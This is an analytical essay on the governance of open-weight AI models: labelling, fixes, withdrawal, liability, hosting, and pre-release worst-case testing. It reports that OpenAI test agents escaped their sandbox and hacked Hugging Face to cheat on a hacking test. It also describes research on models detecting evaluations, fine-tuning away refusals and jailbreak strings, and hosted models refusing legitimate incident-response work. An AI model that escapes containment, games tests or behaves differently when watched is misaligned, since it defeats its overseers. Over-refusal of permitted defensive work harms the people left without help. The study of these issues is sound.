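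How hard it is to keep a labelling commitment depends on the type of content and the wording of the promise. A text watermark shifts the model's word choices into a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. The software that runs the model adds this pattern, so anyone with the weights can get unmarked text by using different software. In mid-2024, Srikumar and colleagues judged that building the watermark into a language model's weights was not yet technically feasible. Bommasani and colleagues write that the watermarking methods of late 2023 didn't survive fine-tuning.

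None of this would put the non-profit in breach of the White House pledge, which covers only audio and visual content. If it published an image model, the pledge would apply to content created by its "publicly available systems", and it isn't obvious that a copy on a stranger's laptop is the developer's system. If such copies count, the non-profit can't keep the promise; otherwise it only has to label the pictures from its own website. Kapoor and colleagues' objection also depends on interpretation. They say labelling rules would be hard for open developers to comply with if governments read them strictly and held the developer responsible for the label however other people adapt or use the model.

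Bommasani and colleagues think it may be more fruitful to label trustworthy content than AI-generated content. A forger who uses an open model has good reason to remove the label from its output, but a newspaper would want to keep a label that helps readers trust its photographs.

### Correcting faults and withdrawing the model

Suppose that private medical records slipped into the training data and the model sometimes repeats them. Basdevant and colleagues note that there is no trivial way to remove a piece of information from a trained model without retraining it, so fixing the model is expensive whether or not its weights are public. A company that runs the model on its own server can add a filter the same afternoon and swap in a retrained model when it is ready, but a developer that has published the weights can't do either for copies that others have downloaded.

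The non-profit can publish a warning, a filter and eventually a second version. If it asks people to register when they download the weights, it can also notify them, but this won't reach people who got their copy elsewhere. Basdevant and colleagues mention attempts to maintain models like open-source software, with outside contributors submitting small patches to the weights for the maintainers to merge. This might produce a correction sooner, but users would still have to install it.

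Withdrawal shows the contrast most clearly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved US institutions when the National Law Review published *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* that month.

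The same letter to the non-profit would have achieved very little. The non-profit could delete its page and stop offering a licence to new users, but every existing copy would still work. Srikumar and colleagues recommend that open developers adopt a policy for retiring models, but acknowledge that the developer will "in effect be unable to decommission" what others have built from the weights. A pledge to "withdraw" a model would therefore mislead the public about what an open developer can do, unless it specified whether that meant ending distribution or disabling existing copies.

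Critics of open release could fairly say that the government's power to switch off a model is valuable in an emergency. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks might still prefer a model that nobody can switch off.

### Who answers for a modified copy?

Suppose a stranger fine-tunes the non-profit's model to write convincing fake messages from a bank, a second stranger puts the altered copy online, and a third uses it to empty somebody's savings account. The thief is clearly to blame, but it is much less clear whether the victim should also be able to sue the non-profit.

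Bommasani and colleagues argue that liability for harm of this kind could discourage open release. They cite a framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley that suggested developers might be liable, and note that some closed developers were already offering to cover copyright claims against their customers. A company can afford to make that offer partly because it controls how customers use the model. Srikumar and colleagues report that by the Partnership on AI workshop in April 2024, state legislatures were considering who should be liable for changes that others make to a model. California's SB 1047 soon drew wide attention to that question.

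Open developers object that responsibility for every later version of a model has no limit. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads, and about 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face are built on them, according to the National Law Review. People also modify the modified copies, and nothing obliges them to tell the original developer. Rakuten AI 3.0 launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, and people discovered that it was built on DeepSeek V3 only by inspecting its configuration files (Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*). If outsiders have to trace the origins of a famous, partly government-funded model this way, a twelve-person non-profit can't be expected to keep track of obscure ones. The responsibility also has no end date, since a copy made in 2026 may still be in use in 2036. It can also cross borders. The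 Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would treat one that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

This is a strong argument against strict liability for everything anyone does with any descendant of a model, but it is much weaker against a narrower rule. The non-profit can reasonably answer for faults that were in the model when it published it, such as the medical records, and could also answer for changes that were easy to foresee. Everybody in the field knows that people fine-tune open models to remove their refusals, so a developer that published without considering this couldn't claim to be surprised. A court could ask whether the developer took reasonable care on the day of release, based only on what it knew and did before that date.

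Some harms also come from copies that someone has clearly adapted to cause them. People have fine-tuned open image models to make sexual pictures of particular individuals without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues think the evidence of added risk is weak in most areas, but they accept that the risk is considerable here. They propose cracking down on the distribution of these adapted models, because the general-purpose originals run on ordinary laptops and it is too late to contain them. That puts responsibility on the people who make and share the harmful versions.

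There is still a danger that nobody takes responsibility. Kapoor and colleagues say that it is unclear how safety work is divided between an open model's developer and its users, and that there are no established norms. They want developers to state which precautions they have taken and which they are leaving to others. The non-profit, for example, might publish a page saying that it has tested the model for help with weapons but that anyone who builds a medical chatbot must test the medical advice. Public Knowledge (2024), a US advocacy group, discussed another option, a "certification and testing safe harbor" for open models. A safe harbor normally protects those who meet its conditions from some legal claims, so a small developer could remove the open-ended risk by doing a known amount of work.

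### Groups without a legal department

The non-profit has employees and a director who can sign a document, but a volunteer collective may have neither. BLOOM had hundreds of authors at many institutions, and it's hard to say which of them could have made a commitment to the White House on behalf of the rest.

The White House pledges are written for an ordinary company. The clause on guarding weights refers to job functions and trade secrets. Volunteers don't have job functions, and a project that shares its work as it goes has no trade secrets. If it posts each snapshot of the weights during training, there may never be unreleased weights to guard. University groups have access to lawyers, but they work for the university and may be reluctant to promise that it will monitor software a professor's students have put online.

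Testing for weapons risks is also difficult. To judge whether a model gives useful advice about a radiological weapon, the tester has to know the right answer, and some of that knowledge is classified. A large American company can arrange for cleared experts to do the work, but a collective with members in a dozen countries probably can't, and even if it did, it couldn't check the results itself.

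Nobody in this debate has established how much testing costs. Srikumar and colleagues say that red-teaming can be resource-intensive but don't put a price on it. Kapoor and colleagues give a firmer figure for training, estimating that the computing for the whole Llama 2 series would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 rental prices (3.3 million hours of chip time at $1.80 an hour). A single model of 30 billion parameters trained on as much data would cost a fraction of that. If a decent outside test costs $50,000, the non-profit can budget for it. If it costs $1 million, it might cost as much as the training. The small developers' complaint about expense is plausible, but without a price we can't tell which developers need relief or how much.

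Some of these problems are less serious than they look. A collective can set up a legal body, as EleutherAI did. Many rules for advanced models also have thresholds that the invented non-profit would fall well below. If it trained its model on two trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 2, the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²³ operations,

which is about 28 times below the EU's threshold for the most advanced models and about 280 times below that of the US executive order. Ten times as much data would still leave it under both. The capacity objection therefore matters most for rules that apply to every published model, whatever its size.

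The objection is also more about small developers than about openness. Bommasani and colleagues say only that open developers are more likely to be short of resources. Meta and Alibaba, which release open models, have plenty of lawyers, while a start-up with a closed model may have none.

### More work before publication

One reply is that open developers should do more before release because they can't monitor, correct or withdraw a model afterwards. Srikumar and colleagues report a suggestion that open models should meet "a higher bar for evaluating risk of abuse or harm than proprietary models" because their developers have fewer remedies after release. For the non-profit, a higher bar might mean stricter filtering of the training data, the deliberately bad fine-tuning described above, and a trial period behind an API.

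People who favour open models sometimes accept conditions on their release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would regularly release capable open models, but each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

The open developers' objection rests on a sound principle that nobody should have to do the impossible. But the non-profit could have withdrawn its model until it published the weights, and its own decision to publish made the duty impossible. A developer that has already made the promise therefore cannot use the impossibility as a defence. The impossibility is still a good reason for an open developer to refuse to make the promise, and for a government to think hard before imposing it.

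The other side's premise is that a developer should keep the means to deal with a dangerous model. A duty to be able to withdraw any model would therefore in effect ban open release, as would a duty to guard weights indefinitely. A government may be right to ban the publication of certain models, but it should say that it is doing so and justify the ban with evidence about the harm those models could do. Losing the power to withdraw a model does the public almost no harm if people can already download dozens that are at least as capable, but it might be intolerable if the model could walk a novice through making a dangerous virus. Srikumar and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had yet spelled out the level of risk that should count against open release.

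More testing can't fully replace monitoring. Monitoring is valuable partly because people use models in ways nobody thought to test, and Srikumar and colleagues concede that red-teaming may not anticipate every misuse. A higher testing bar makes an open release safer but not equivalent to a hosted one, and it raises costs for the developers who can least afford them.

### What hosting companies could do

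Other companies could take on some of the duties that the non-profit gives up, depending on where each copy of the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who can monitor prompts | Who can install a fix or stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | The developer | The developer |
| A specialist host, such as Together AI | The host | The host, perhaps at the developer's request |
| A rented cloud server | The customer; the cloud provider may not know which model is running | The customer; the provider can close the account |
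| A private laptop | The user | The user |

A specialist host is in nearly the same position as a company with a closed model, and Srikumar and colleagues say these hosts should monitor use directly and enforce their own terms. The non-profit could ask Together AI to replace the first version with the corrected one. If the host agreed, everyone using the model there would get the fix at once, but a permissive licence would also allow it to refuse and keep the old version. The Manhattan Institute notes that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the bare cost of computing, which gives each host a reason to spend less on monitoring unless a rule binds them all.

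Sites that only store the files can do less. Hugging Face does both jobs, but it doesn't learn what people do with the models they download. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that such sites take complaints, remove models adapted to do harm, and perhaps check the documentation of certain models before accepting an upload. They caution that checking first fits badly with projects that post new versions constantly, and that it might turn a neutral platform into a publisher, with a publisher's responsibilities. Enforcement depends on people logging in, so it works better against those who upload models than against those who download them.

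It is uncertain how much use these measures would cover. Srikumar and colleagues say it is unclear how far people prefer cloud versions to running models themselves. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models, many of them open, accounted for roughly 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts. Hosts therefore handle a lot of traffic for open models, but the figure excludes models people run on their own laptops.

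A model's size probably affects whether people use a host more than their preferences do. Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models of 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Atlantic Council. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1,400 gigabytes of memory, eleven times what the new laptops offer. Most people who want to use it will need a host or a rented cluster, so duties on hosts would cover much of its use. Those duties would be far less effective for the non-profit's model, which a thief can run at home.

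## Does publishing weights lead to better testing and defence?

Open developers also argue that withholding weights harms safety by shutting out the people who would have found a model's faults. Meta made a similar argument about Llama 2 in 2023. In July 2026, technology companies repeated it in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging US policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They argue that open weights let many teams examine a model and improve its safeguards, and that people who defend against cyberattacks can then have tools as good as the attackers'.

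If open-source developers are right that publishing weights improves testing and defence, a commitment to withhold weights reduces safety in those respects, and anyone who proposes one should take that into account. But the two claims need separate evidence, because a researcher can spend a year studying why a model misbehaves, while a company has only hours to respond to an intruder in its network.

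### The comparison with open-source software

The letter's signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now runs much of the internet. If a programmer notices that a web server fails to check who is asking for a file, she can identify the faulty line, write a correction and send it to the program's maintainers. They can read the correction before accepting it, and automatic updates then carry it to most users.

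Model weights can't be corrected line by line as source code can. In a model with 70 billion weights, nobody can find the one that produces bad medical advice, because the behaviour depends on a great many of them at once. Testers can find the fault by asking the model questions, but the usual remedy is more training, which may fix the answer to one version of a question and leave another version as bad as before.

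*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) draws on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on when publication helps defenders more than attackers. The balance between them depends on whether each side could have got the knowledge anyway and can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether a good fix exists, and how easily the fix reaches everyone. Open-source software usually does well on these counts. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that highly capable AI models will do worse, especially on the last two.

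They also point out that users often don't install software patches, even though the patches protect them. A safety update to a model often removes something the model could do, which gives some users a reason to keep the old version. Their example is someone who uses an image model to make nude art.

Seger and colleagues think openness helps most with the problems that least resemble software bugs. A company can find a security flaw in a login page with its own staff and a bounty programme. An unexpected ability is much harder to discover, and may appear only after someone retrains the model or connects it to other tools. The more people try unusual things with a model, the more likely one of them is to find such an ability.

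Research on open models may help attackers as well as defenders. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used open models to generate strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude, so the companies that make them learned about a weakness in their products at the same time as anyone who wanted to exploit it.

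Finding a fault also doesn't mean that anyone will fix it. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, got Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to produce dangerous instructions in 2026. Mindgard told Moonshot and got no reply, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Mindgard might have published a patch if the fault had been in open-source software, but with a model it could at best have retrained its own copy and hoped that other people would switch to it.

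Supporters of open models recognise that access to a model's weights isn't enough to ensure good testing. In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 experts to plan a more decentralised kind of AI safety work, with methods that outsiders could audit. According to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* (2024), the obstacles they identified in open AI included high costs, a shortage of safety tools and expertise, and inconsistent benchmarks.

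### What researchers can do with a copy of the weights

Many tests need no weights. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a poison, a tester can ask it, and Seger and colleagues accept that an API is often enough for this kind of evaluation. A researcher with a copy of the weights can also:

- record the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a prompt, which may contain information that its answer doesn't reveal;
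- change the activations or retrain the model, without a company deciding which changes or training data to allow;
- repeat an experiment a year later on exactly the same model, which may be impossible with a hosted model because the company can alter or withdraw it.

Some recent research has relied on this access to study whether a model can detect when it is being tested. This matters for release commitments because a model that detects a test might behave well until the test is over.

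*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether models' activations differ between test prompts and ordinary use. Earlier work had found this effect in a single 70-billion-parameter model. The new study covers 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Because 0.5 is no better than guessing, they measured awareness as the score's distance from 0.5. They found that awareness rose with model size along a power law, meaning that each doubling of size multiplies it by the same factor.

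The abstract presents this as a way to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models, which goes too far, because a model can contain the information that it is in a test without acting on it. If the power law describes the plotted distance, it must also stop holding at some point, since that distance can't exceed 0.5. Kimi K3 is also 40 times the size of the largest model in the study.

Other researchers could check the result themselves because they could download the same kinds of model. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) re-examined the scaling claim within model families, which makes sense because models from different families differ in much more than size. It used an existing public benchmark, the Situational Awareness Dataset, and found that the depth at which the signal appears in the network shifts as models grow.

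*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) asked whether these signals show awareness at all, or only that the model has learned what benchmark questions look like. One experiment gave a small DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented a situation as either real or hypothetical, to see whether its safety behaviour changed. Another varied the framing of harmful requests, at five levels, across 35 models. The paper concluded that the term "evaluation awareness" lumps together several things.

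The researchers could have compared the behaviour of the 35 models through APIs, if the companies allowed it. But they also wanted to test whether altering a model's hidden states changed its behaviour, which required the weights or nearly equivalent access. The probes in the 2025 study required the same access.

This is good evidence that open weights help safety research, but weaker evidence against withholding any particular frontier model, since a 70-billion-parameter model was large enough for the 2025 study. Seger and colleagues noted in 2023 that techniques for studying a model's internals were too immature to use on the largest models, and researchers outside the big companies often lacked the computers to run them. However, some abilities appear only in the largest models, and nobody can study those in a small one.

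### Hugging Face investigates an attack

The best-known case for open models in cyber defence comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents when they escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information that would help them cheat on a test of hacking skill. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it three days later without knowing who was behind it.

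Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that, after the company's monitoring system raised the alarm, staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which had refused a large part of the work.

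The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own servers and used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates this took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data and stolen credentials also stayed on its systems.

The headline of CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* overstates GLM 5.2's role, because Hugging Face describes using the model to analyse the attack rather than to stop it. OpenAI corroborated the main facts of Hugging Face's account, confirming that Hugging Face had stopped the activity and was already investigating it with open-source models when the two companies made contact.

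David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used the Hugging Face episode to argue that American companies shouldn't limit their models on tasks that Chinese ones will do, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). He also claimed on X that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but this is only his own account. Hugging Face's disclosure was more careful, stating that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Delangue, its chief executive, was blunter and told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, so he has a commercial reason to make this argument.

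The Hugging Face case shows that a hosted model's safeguards can block a legitimate defender when help is most needed, and it was not entirely isolated. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April about new settings in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and being refused on cybersecurity grounds. In The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, a writer reports that their own team had an experience like Hugging Face's.

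But none of these stories shows how often safeguards block defenders, or how many attackers the same safeguards stopped. Judging the safeguards fairly would require both numbers.

The case is also more about refusals than about weights. A closed model that didn't refuse the request could have analysed the log, though the data would have left Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which dates from mid-April according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), already let security professionals apply to have some blocks adjusted for such work. An earlier version of Anthropic's terms covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable, so approval might have solved part of the problem. Hugging Face didn't say in its disclosure whether it had applied.

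We also can't tell from the attack whether open weights help attackers, because the attacking agents ran on OpenAI's own closed models. Hugging Face has more computing power than most victims will have, and one reader commenting on its disclosure asked whether a small firm without expensive servers could do the same. Another replied that GLM 5.2 would run on four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop machines, which is encouraging if true.

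### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

The letter's signatories generalise from such cases, arguing that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" because attackers use advanced AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in an Anthropic post a few days later. He agreed with much of the letter and denied wanting a ban on open weights, but he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

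His example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even if everything went as well as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up covid vaccines.

Amodei and the signatories could both be right, since the letter covers cyberattacks and never mentions biology. Whether wider access helps defenders more than attackers depends heavily on how fast defenders can fix a weakness. If a new open model is very good at finding software flaws, a cloud company can run it on its own code and fix every server it owns the next day. Hugging Face had closed the holes the agents used by the time it disclosed the attack. For companies like these, wider access probably favours defence. But a hospital that relies on an old scanner may have to wait months for the manufacturer's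 patch, if one ever comes, and attackers can use the same model to find the flaw in the meantime.

An AI agent can also fail thousands of times and still succeed if one route works. Most of the 17,600 actions that the agents took against Hugging Face achieved nothing, according to Forlini. AI makes labour cheaper for defenders too, as it did when Hugging Face used it on its log, but they still have to close every route, and someone has to check that the fixes don't break anything.

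A fix also protects only those who adopt it. The agents got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. OpenAI reported the flaw and JFrog fixed it, but anyone running an old copy remains exposed until they update. Vaccines are far harder to roll out than software fixes. AI might shorten the design stage, but people still have to run trials, build factories and persuade the public to take the vaccine, while an attacker with a virus doesn't need that cooperation.

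The signatories have a good argument where defenders control their own systems and can patch them quickly, but Amodei has the better one on biological weapons. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at both computer security and virology, it can't release one skill without the other.

Amodei would settle such questions with rigorous testing before release. Testing would address part of the problem, since it can measure how much a model helps a novice with a virus. But the balance between attack and defence also depends on how quickly hospitals update their scanners and how many people accept a vaccine, which a test can't measure.

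### Outside testing without publication

Seger and colleagues want outside scrutiny too, but think developers can get much of it at less risk. Their main alternative is structured access, in which a developer gives chosen outsiders more access than ordinary customers get but doesn't publish the weights. One version is a research API, which gives trusted researchers looser limits on fine-tuning. Another is a gated download, which gives approved people their own copy of the model.

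| Form of access | What an outsider can do | Who controls it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Ask questions, record answers and sometimes fine-tune within limits | The company |
| Research API | Fine-tune more freely and perhaps study internals, depending on the design | The company |
| Gated download | Study, alter and rerun the model | The developer, unless somebody leaks the weights |
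| Published weights | Study, alter and rerun the model | Nobody |

Open developers object that structured access requires somebody to decide who can use a model. After the July attack, according to CNA, Delangue wrote on X that all defenders, "not just a few selected ones", needed more powerful models without restrictions. The same objection applies to research, since a company that chooses its own critics may prefer lenient ones. Seger and colleagues share this worry and suggest that auditors be independently selected, that audit reports go to the public or a government overseer, and that a body representing several interests control researchers' access.

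Since 2023, government testers have had better access to closed models than sceptics might have expected. Anthropic has given British and American government teams versions of its models with no safeguards, with full safeguards and with several levels in between. It also gave them internal documents and live scores from its classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful use. This access is better than published weights for testing the safety systems around a hosted model, because published weights come without those systems.

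This approach works less well as a way to hold a company to account. After the July attack, OpenAI worked with METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, on an outside assessment of how its models had behaved, and an independent report is to follow, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But one of the models involved was an internal prototype, which OpenAI has since encrypted and closed to its own researchers, as Forlini reported in July. That may well be a sensible precaution, but it also means that no independent scientist can repeat the experiment.

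Bounties reach many more people. OpenAI's early trial with ChatGPT offered $20,000 in prizes and drew over 1,500 submissions, although Seger and colleagues report that it found little that the company's own testers had missed. Anthropic now pays outsiders who find ways past its classifiers. Bounties suit that work well because it requires only a text box, but they don't give anyone access to a model's activations.

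Security teams' access has improved since the attack. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme within days. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on 6 October 2026, has a Defense Access tier that explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, the work Hugging Face needed to do. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. In the spring, a researcher writing for AppSec Santa was refused help in the morning and was approved by the afternoon.

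Two days is too long for a firm that has just discovered an intruder, though it is fine for one that applies well before it needs help. Approved users may still meet refusals. They generally have to let Anthropic retain their data, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A start-up also can't yet sell a security product that lets its customers prompt the model directly. Delangue's complaint about needing permission therefore still applies, though permission is now easier to get.

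The company may not control who has access, either. When the US government's export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter. Z.AI couldn't have cut off Hugging Face's access to GLM 5.2 in the middle of an investigation, even under a government order.

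Structured access has dangers too, because testers often need a model without its usual protections. In evaluations that Anthropic reported on 30 July, three Claude models running without their normal cyber safeguards got into real computer systems after an outside evaluator's misconfigured environment let them reach the internet. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that outside testing has since restarted with new controls. Open release doesn't avoid this danger, because anyone who tests a powerful open model can make the same mistake, and its developer can't halt testing while everybody checks their settings.

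Staged release starts with a trial behind an API and can end in full publication. In the version that Seger and colleagues describe, the developer offers successively larger models, watches what people do with each and fixes problems before moving on. If it has to add many safeguards along the way, that is a strong sign that it shouldn't publish the weights, because users could then remove those safeguards. During the delay, rivals may take the market unless they have to wait as well, and people who would benefit from the model go without it.

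Delaying the release of weights would hurt defenders more than researchers. The teams that studied evaluation awareness needed models that don't change, but could probably have done most of their work on weights published a year late. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 about a month after its release. If Z.AI had withheld the weights for a year of staged testing, Hugging Face would have had to read its log with an older open model or wait for a company to approve its application.

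## What can testing before release show about a model that others can modify?

Test results will probably strongly influence a developer's decision about whether to publish a model's weights. A company with a closed model can test roughly what its customers will use, including the filters around the model. An open developer can test the version it uploads, but many people will run modified versions.

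### From refusals to abilities

Suppose a model refuses 990 out of 1,000 dangerous requests in a test. That result is a fair guide to how the model will respond to customers if it stays on its developer's servers, but if anyone can download the model, the result applies only to unmodified copies. People have repeatedly removed the safeguards from open-weight models at little cost, and the founder of Mindgard told CBS News that every open-weight model has an altered version without them.

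Some users weaken the safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A hospital that trains a model on its own medical notes could therefore end up with a less cautious model than the one the developer tested.

Refusal tests also don't show whether a model could answer the questions it refuses. Two models that refuse the same question about a virus get the same score, even if only one of them is able to give a useful answer. Only that model becomes dangerous when somebody removes the refusals.

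According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), developers of open models tended to report their models' refusals of harmful requests. The paper proposes worst-case testing instead, in which the developer trains a copy of its own model to stop refusing and to become as good as possible at something dangerous, then measures how capable the copy is. If the copy is still not much use to an attacker, the developer has decent evidence for publishing the model. The original's refusals are no reason to publish if the copy does well, because others can also train the model to stop refusing.

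Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users can download a copy that a professional team has altered, so the developer has to assume a strong attacker even if most users are unskilled.

Few developers had reported testing deliberately altered versions of their open models by late 2025. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the documentation for ten popular families of open models released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report of such tests. The nine without one included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, and the count doesn't cover later models. Z.AI has since co-written the framework by Tse and colleagues, under which worst-case testing is a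 necessary step before an open release.

### OpenAI tries to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes and ran its worst-case tests on the larger one, which has about 117 billion parameters. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could match.

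OpenAI tested gpt-oss for risks in two areas, biology and cybersecurity. It also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research, but it left this out of the tests because gpt-oss was far from the company's threshold and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, after which it refused almost nothing and was about as capable as before. Then they trained one copy further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles from competitions. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of danger in both areas. In biology they also compared them with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

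| Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | One point above o3 |
| OpenAI's three other biology tests | Below o3 |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | About 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

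The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the biology gain to the model no longer refusing and having a browser. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing rarely helped with them. The model mostly failed the hacking tests for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

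OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results to assess whether an attacker could train gpt-oss up to the High level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach that level in either area. OpenAI also concluded that the release wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues confirm that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

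The answer to the second question depended partly on timing. When testing began, OpenAI was comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the altered model generally beat. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during testing and performed well enough to make gpt-oss look like a small advance, though it would have looked like a larger one a few weeks earlier.

The comparison with other open models was otherwise biased against gpt-oss, because OpenAI retrained only gpt-oss to be dangerous. The other models could probably be made more dangerous than their scores suggest, which supports OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little risk.

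The comparison with o3 is less comforting, because OpenAI had treated another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology only a few weeks earlier. A model about as capable as o3 may therefore not have been far below the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues report that the altered gpt-oss and o3 had similar average scores on SecureBio's automated tests, but the model card, which covers a wider set of SecureBio's exercises, rates the altered gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth.

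OpenAI let METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang review its methods. They read an early draft and confidential details of the training data, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked highly urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting, with questions about procedures that experts had used themselves and that weren't online. All the models scored below 36.4%, the score needed to rank in the top fifth of the PhD-level experts who took the same test.

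This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it applies only to one model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach the High level.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

A developer whose model does too well in a worst-case test can keep the weights private, or it can try to build a model that is harder to make dangerous. Training a finished model to refuse or forget has not worked well. Casper and colleagues report that when independent testers attack the best of these methods, the methods hold out for only several hundred steps of further training. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text.)

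In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start. Some of the researchers work at EleutherAI, itself an open developer, and others at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on the full set of documents and others on a set without documents on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons.

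Their filter first looked for telltale terms. The strictest version discarded every document with at least two of them, between 8% and 9% of the total. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and restored the ones that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training, so smaller developers can use it too.

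They then attacked their own models by training them on the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the other safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. That matters for users like the hospital, who don't want to remove any safeguards. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

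Filtering has a serious gap, because a model can still use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. The filtered models did well when the questions came with a passage that contained the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's handling of dangerous text closed this gap, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages used together.

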